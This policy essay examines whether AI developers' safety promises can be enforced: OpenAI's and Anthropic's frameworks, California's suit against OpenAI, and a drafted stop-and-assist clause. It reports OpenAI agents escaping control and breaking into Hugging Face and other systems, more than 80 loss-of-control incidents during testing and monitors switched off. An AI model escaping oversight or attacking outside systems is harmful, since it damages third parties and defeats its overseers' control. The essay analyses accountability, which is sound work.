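| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
| Risks covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Cyberattacks, biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, loss of control |
| Most dangerous level of capability | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt to development; no release unless the remaining risk is acceptable |
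| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Covered "in some cases" |
| Outside experts | OpenAI will work with them on testing | OpenAI "may solicit" their input |
| Fines under SB 53 for not following it | Probably none | Up to $1 million per violation |

The new framework covers smaller disasters and adds manipulation, which the older Preparedness Framework leaves out. But it drops an important duty to stop development. Both documents describe the highest level of cyber capability in almost identical words, as a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches that level.

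OpenAI (2026) says the documents serve different purposes. The Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law, while the new framework applies the relevant parts to particular regulations. According to the new framework, the older one is meant to advance the science and to change as OpenAI learns, so its definitions may not match the statutes. This is a reasonable way to run a safety policy, because the company would probably publish fewer ambitious ideas if each one exposed it to fines.

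Not For Private Gain replied that leaving promises out of the enforceable document "casts serious doubt" on OpenAI's commitment to them. A gap in the older Preparedness Framework soon added weight to that doubt. In August OpenAI made a preliminary finding that Astra, its next model, might have reached the critical cyber level. The framework contained no safeguards for that level, because OpenAI had meant to write them before any model reached it. The company paused some of its work, announced new safeguards on 18 August and restarted its largest training run ten days later. OpenAI could argue that the announcement specified the safeguards and so ended the halt. A critic could answer that OpenAI wrote the standard and judged its own compliance in the same month. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify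 these practices".

Some laws still apply to the older framework. If OpenAI told the public that it had halted development at the critical level but secretly continued, an attorney general could call that deceptive. SB 53 also forbids misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, whichever document contains them. But OpenAI can openly amend the older framework without much legal risk.

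### Anthropic gives up its pause

Anthropic keeps the same two kinds of document. It wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, for SB 53, and it describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The voluntary policy contained the company's best-known promise, dating from 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors were doing.

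Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, it commits to a delay only if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues in the policy that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the world may end up less safe. It also took on new duties, including publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and having them reviewed by outsiders.

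Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw the change as evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without the single moment of alarm that a fixed threshold was supposed to provide. Other critics say Anthropic could have made the same argument about competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and gained a reputation from it.

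Anthropic's argument is serious, and a pause by one company might well achieve little. But it does not justify letting the company's own executives judge whether the exception applies. A company with a trillion dollars at stake can easily talk itself into a convenient answer about whether it is leading and whether the risk is significant. The old promise was demanding and fairly easy to check. Anthropic dropped it after less than three years and needed no outsider's permission to do so.

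Anyone who objected had little legal recourse. Anthropic made the change publicly, so it deceived nobody about its policy from then on. A plaintiff would therefore have to prove that the company had never meant to pause. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its reasons within 30 days of making a significant change to its compliance framework, but this requirement does not cover the voluntary policy.

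### California's case against OpenAI

California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, is the most serious attempt so far to hold an AI developer liable in court for its statements about safety. It covers more than the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

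That gap shows what an investigator with a subpoena can add. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, complains that he got much less than he asked for, mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. Even so, he learned a number that people reading OpenAI's reports could not have known.

The first legal ground is the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. "Constant oversight" is easier to disprove than "strict control", which sounds like puffery, because some of OpenAI's monitors were off during the evaluations that led to the attack. OpenAI could reply that people choose a chatbot for its answers and don't care how the company supervises its experiments. But California's supreme court let the case against Nike go ahead even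 though the conditions in its suppliers' factories didn't make its shoes any worse.

The second ground is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a whole community shares. It suits a beneficiary as broad as humanity because the state does not have to identify an injured individual or prove that anyone made a promise. California cities and counties used it against three companies that had promoted lead paint, and in 2019 the companies agreed to pay $305 million toward cleaning up homes. Those homes still had lead paint on their walls, but if OpenAI has changed its testing by the time of a trial, it will argue that no nuisance is left to stop.

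Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of profits from them, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI Group and the OpenAI Foundation. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a judge counts violations. Counting one for each of the fifty-odd undisclosed incidents would bring it to about $270,000, while counting one for each of ten million misled Californians would bring it to $50 billion. In a 2022 appeal over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, at $1,250 for each of hundreds of thousands of violations arising from the marketing materials in circulation. A judge is unlikely to approve a penalty close to $50 billion, but even the possibility gives the state bargaining power that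 the restructuring agreements do not.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit singles out the company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published since July and to its stronger safeguards. He has a point, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also broken into other organizations' systems, but that is a better reason to sue more companies than to dismiss this case.

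Other states are using similar laws. At least eight had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children and vulnerable adults. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). The Alabama Attorney General (2026) has subpoenaed OpenAI's records about the July attack.

The restructuring agreements do not appear in the caption or opening allegations of California's complaint, although the same attorney general negotiated them. A claim under the mission-only rule would depend on what directors knew and thought, but for a deception claim the attorney general can compare OpenAI's public statements with its logs. He could still bring a separate claim under the agreements.

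## A worked example: rewriting OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with too little time for safety. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Few companies have promised to help a competitor win. OpenAI could lose more by keeping this promise than by keeping any of its others, but the wording gives outsiders almost no way to tell when it applies.

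### What the Charter leaves open

| Question | Under the Charter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who owes the duty? | "We", which in 2018 meant a single nonprofit | Whether the nonprofit, the business or both must act now |
| What exactly is owed? | To "stop competing" and "start assisting" | Any measure in time, staff or computing power |
| Who can see? | Only OpenAI | A duty to show anyone how it compares itself with rivals |
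| Who can act? | Nobody in particular | A named enforcer |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing specific | A penalty or an automatic consequence |
| Who can change the promise? | In practice, OpenAI | Notice, or anyone else's consent |

OpenAI gave a numerical threshold only as an example, writing that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and didn't say whose estimate would count. If a rival's chief scientist put the chance at 60% and OpenAI's put it at 40%, nobody would be responsible for settling the disagreement. A board that shares Altman's expectation of AGI by the end of 2026 also has little reason to look for a rival that is ahead.

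OpenAI may already have dropped its stop-and-assist promise. Altman (2026) listed five principles in *Our principles* in April, and stop-and-assist is not among them. He wrote only that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He also promised to be transparent about changes to the company's principles, but he didn't explain this omission, which Desmarais (2026) pointed out the next day in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*. In June, OpenAI (2026) named the five principles as the guide to its work. Not For Private Gain argues that the restructuring agreements still require the business to adopt the Charter, and it has asked OpenAI to confirm the stop-and-assist promise and describe its preparations.

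There is a decent case for dropping the promise, because two leading developers working together would concentrate a great deal of power. In the same Charter, OpenAI promised not to help "unduly concentrate power", and Altman now lists resisting such concentration first. Any rewrite should therefore limit how long the help lasts and what it is for.

### Microsoft's AGI clause

OpenAI has already signed a contract whose terms depended on whether it had built AGI. In 2019 it licensed only its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, so Microsoft's commercial rights did not cover AGI. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason never to accept that it had arrived.

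*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through seven years of announcements. According to documents that The Information reported on in 2024, the companies had agreed that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This test depends on a forecast of what a system could earn, which accountants can't measure the way they measure profit already earned. The figure also has little to do with the Charter's definition of AGI, since a very popular chatbot might earn $100 billion without outperforming people at most work.

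In October 2025, the companies changed the process so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Large sums depended on the panel's decision, because OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also end then, or in 2030 if that came first. The announcement didn't cover who would choose the experts, what they could see or how long they would have. The panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so OpenAI could prevent a review by not declaring it.

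On 27 February 2026 the companies stated that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they signed new terms, under which OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. The panel had lasted just under six months, with no public sign that it ever met.

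Microsoft and OpenAI had good lawyers and a direct financial interest in a workable trigger, and yet they preferred fixed dates. The stop-and-assist trigger depends on how close a rival is to building AGI, so a date can't replace it. But a panel could at least meet on fixed dates, whether or not OpenAI has declared anything.

### The promise, line by line

The new version belongs in OpenAI Group's certificate, next to the mission. Delaware law allows a certificate to take a decision away from the board, while a contract that tries to do so is easier to challenge. The numbers here are illustrations, and the parties would have to negotiate the actual ones.

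> OpenAI Group, every company it controls and any successor owe this duty. The OpenAI Foundation must use its voting power to make them fulfill it.

Like the Windfall Clause, this covers affiliates, so OpenAI can't move the work into a sister company.

> The duty begins when another developer's best system matches experienced professionals on at least 40% of the panel's test projects and scores more than five points above OpenAI's best system, on two quarterly tests in a row.

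This line follows the Charter's definition of AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. "Most" means more than 50%, so 40% is close to meeting it. Each quarter the panel would choose 400 new projects, spread across occupations in proportion to the wages they pay.

The projects need to be long, perhaps 100 hours each. In September 2025 OpenAI published a test called GDPval, based on tasks that typically took professionals about a day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the professionals on nearly half of them, and OpenAI's best model did so on about 40%. A trigger based on that test would have come close to requiring OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic and start assisting it, even though hardly anyone considered Claude Opus 4.1 close to AGI.

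Requiring two results in a row reduces the chance that luck decides the outcome. With 400 projects, two equally good systems would show a five-point gap in the rival's favor about 7% of the time in a single test, but less than 1% of the time in two consecutive tests. At $100 an hour, the professionals' work would cost around $4 million per test, which OpenAI could easily afford.

> The other developer qualifies if it publishes a safety framework, has let outside assessors work inside the company for the past year, and has corrected every serious fault they reported.

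These conditions replace "value-aligned, safety-conscious". They are cruder, since a company can meet all three and still be reckless. But OpenAI could no longer rule out a rival just by doubting its values.

> A panel of five decides by majority within 30 days of each test. The Safety and Security Committee chooses two members, the attorneys general of California and Delaware choose two, and those four choose the fifth. No member may have worked for, advised or directly held shares in an AI developer in the three years before joining.

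The conflict rule would exclude many of the most knowledgeable candidates, but *OpenAI Report Card* shows why it matters. It reports that Altman holds stakes worth over $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Paul Christiano, a committee member and former Anthropic trustee, should not help choose the panel if Anthropic is the likely beneficiary.

> Every quarter OpenAI gives the panel its best system, including any it uses only internally, and records of its largest training runs. The panel publishes a list of anything OpenAI refuses to provide.

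The list of refusals comes from Transluce's terms. OpenAI would have little reason to hide a strong internal model from this panel, because a low score would bring it closer to having to stop and assist. It would be more tempted to train on similar projects, so the panel needs new ones each time.

> Within seven days of the decision, OpenAI pauses every training run that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of its largest run so far, and releases no model that scores higher than the models it already sells. The pause lasts 180 days, and the panel may renew it after a new test. The pause ends early if a developer that does not qualify comes within five points of the leader.

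OpenAI could still earn revenue by selling its existing models. The limit on computing power has a precedent in the October 2025 Microsoft deal, which set compute thresholds for any AGI that Microsoft developed with OpenAI's technology before OpenAI declared AGI. The early ending is a response to Anthropic's argument that careless developers gain when careful ones pause.

This line has a serious gap because OpenAI's certificate can't bind Microsoft. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's models through 2032 and has been free since October 2025 to pursue AGI alone or with others. If OpenAI stopped, Microsoft could hire the idle researchers and carry on.

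> Within 30 days OpenAI offers the other developer 20% of its computing power, at no charge, for safety testing, monitoring and security. It also offers paid leave to up to 300 employees who volunteer to help with that work.

If OpenAI spent $40 billion a year on computing, this would cost about $4 billion over 180 days. Limiting the help to safety work departs from the Charter, in which OpenAI seems to have meant help with building AGI itself. But the limit reduces the danger of concentrating power. OpenAI can only offer help, because the rival might refuse it. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's directors reportedly approached Dario Amodei about merging with Anthropic, and he turned them down. Microsoft could have been another obstacle until April 2026, when its license became non-exclusive.

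> Either attorney general, or a nonprofit named in this clause, may take a breach to arbitration without proving any loss. The arbitrator must rule within 30 days.

FAO has a similar role under the Plant Treaty's contracts. The deadline matters because the pause might end long before an ordinary lawsuit reached trial.

> OpenAI releases no new model until the arbitrator confirms that it is complying. For each week of breach, it also pays 1% of its previous year's revenue to a trust that no AI developer controls.

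A company with revenue of $40 billion would pay about $10 billion for ignoring the whole 180 days, or 10,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53. A company that expected AGI to be worth trillions might still choose to pay, so the ban on releases is the stronger deterrent. A court might also strike down the payment, because American judges generally refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is out of proportion to the likely harm, and nobody can estimate the harm here.

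> Any change needs the consent of the panel and both attorneys general, after 90 days' public notice. Nobody may change the trigger while another developer scores above 30%.

The ban on late changes is meant to prevent a repeat of what happened to OpenAI's cap on investors' returns. Delaware law is somewhat unclear on whether outsiders can veto changes to a certificate, so the nonprofit should also promise the attorneys general that it will use its own veto against any change they oppose.

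### A rival that hides its progress

Suppose a developer sells a model that scores 30% but has an internal one that scores 45%. The panel can buy access to the public model but can't demand access to the internal one, so OpenAI would never have to stop. This is partly the right result, since a project that refuses all outside checks hasn't shown that it is safe. But a careful developer might keep its better model secret because it fears theft, or because announcing a lead would make its competitors speed up.

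The panel could accept a system in confidence, and the offer of free computing power would give some rivals a reason to come forward. But the panel's decision would still reveal roughly how far ahead the rival was. A secret government project would have even less reason to cooperate, and OpenAI can't change that by rewording its certificate.

### A board that disputes the result

Which company is ahead is already debatable. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026), Karpf wrote that Anthropic was winning the AI race, citing its two profitable quarters and its preparations to go public. OpenAI's directors could reply that profits are weak evidence of who will build AGI first.

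Suppose the panel's tests put Anthropic at 44% and OpenAI at 37% twice in a row. OpenAI's directors might object that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause and that its models have broken into other organizations' systems. Under the Charter, they could avoid stopping simply by concluding that Anthropic wasn't "safety-conscious". Under the new version, they could raise the same objections with the panel, but the pause would apply in the meantime. An arbitrator could overturn the panel's decision only if the panel had broken its own rules.

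Investors would have good reason to dislike this. Five people they did not choose could hold up OpenAI's most valuable work, and a wrong decision would cost billions. The panel could also make a mistake that hurts the public, for example by pausing the developer with better safeguards. But the alternative is to leave the decision with directors, most of whom also sit on the business's board.

### Competition law

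The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, which may include an agreement to slow down together. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow its progress for safety. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

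Six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in *Buist v. Anthropic*, seeking triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and allege a deal "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

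*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. This favors the new wording, because OpenAI would owe the pause to the public and the rival would promise nothing in return. The legal risk would rise if Anthropic adopted a matching clause, since a plaintiff could call the two clauses an offer and an acceptance.

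The offer of help is harder to defend because it needs a contract between competitors, and a good motive may not make that contract legal. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites a Supreme Court case about the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose members had agreed not to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but in 1978 the court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. A 1984 federal law treats joint research ventures more leniently and could cover the safety work. But it generally doesn't protect an agreement that a partner will stop its other research, so the pause should be left out of the contract with the rival.

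Most of the Chamber's experts opposed a special antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it would challenge a plan. Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate over exemptions suggests. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as an attempt to protect themselves from competition, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The head of the Federal Trade Commission has similar doubts, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

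OpenAI should therefore ask for an opinion long before the trigger is close and should not be able to use the law as a vague excuse.

> OpenAI will ask the Justice Department for a business review letter within 60 days of adopting this clause. Competition law excuses OpenAI only from a step that a court or agency has forbidden in writing.

A favorable letter would not stop subscribers from suing, but it would make the risk smaller.

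### A test that wears out

A test that is hard in 2027 may be easy in 2029. If OpenAI and its rivals all scored 90%, no rival would be five points ahead and the duty would not begin, even though the race might be at its most dangerous.

> The panel may replace the test once a year, after running the old and new tests side by side and publishing both sets of scores. If three developers score above 50%, the nonprofit must propose a new trigger within 90 days and ask a Delaware court to approve it.

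The court's role comes from cy-près, the charity-law doctrine that lets courts update an outdated purpose. Judges know little about AI benchmarks, but they would have the panel's evidence and the attorney general's opinion, and OpenAI could not let the promise lapse on its own. Nobody could show that OpenAI had broken Altman's looser expectation of working with "other AGI efforts", though it does suit a race among many developers better, because it would let OpenAI join several of them in a pause. The new clause assumes a single leader.

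### Other proposals for enforcing the mission

Other critics rely less on OpenAI's consent. In the AI Now Institute's November 2026 report, Lévesque concludes that legal structure alone doesn't hold AI developers to their missions. The institute's announcement in *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026) points to shareholder activism and the stricter duties that securities law puts on listed companies as ways for advocates to apply pressure.

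These levers don't depend on any developer agreeing to a new promise, and Anthropic's listing has already made them available at that company. But a shareholder proposal at Anthropic can't pass without the founders' support, and securities law protects investors, who may be happy for a company to break its promise to help rivals.

In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks between companies until Washington provides leadership. Their proposal could help several developers slow down at once, but it would not oblige any of them to stop. One of the Chamber's experts would go further and have the government regulate AI models in advance, which would bind even developers that never made a promise.

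Not For Private Gain makes the most modest request, asking OpenAI only to state whether the promise still stands and how it would work. An answer would matter more if OpenAI went public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. If OpenAI repeated the promise in a prospectus without a plan for keeping it, people who bought the shares might have a legal claim. The company's lawyers could remove that risk by writing a plan or, much more easily, by leaving the promise out of the prospectus.
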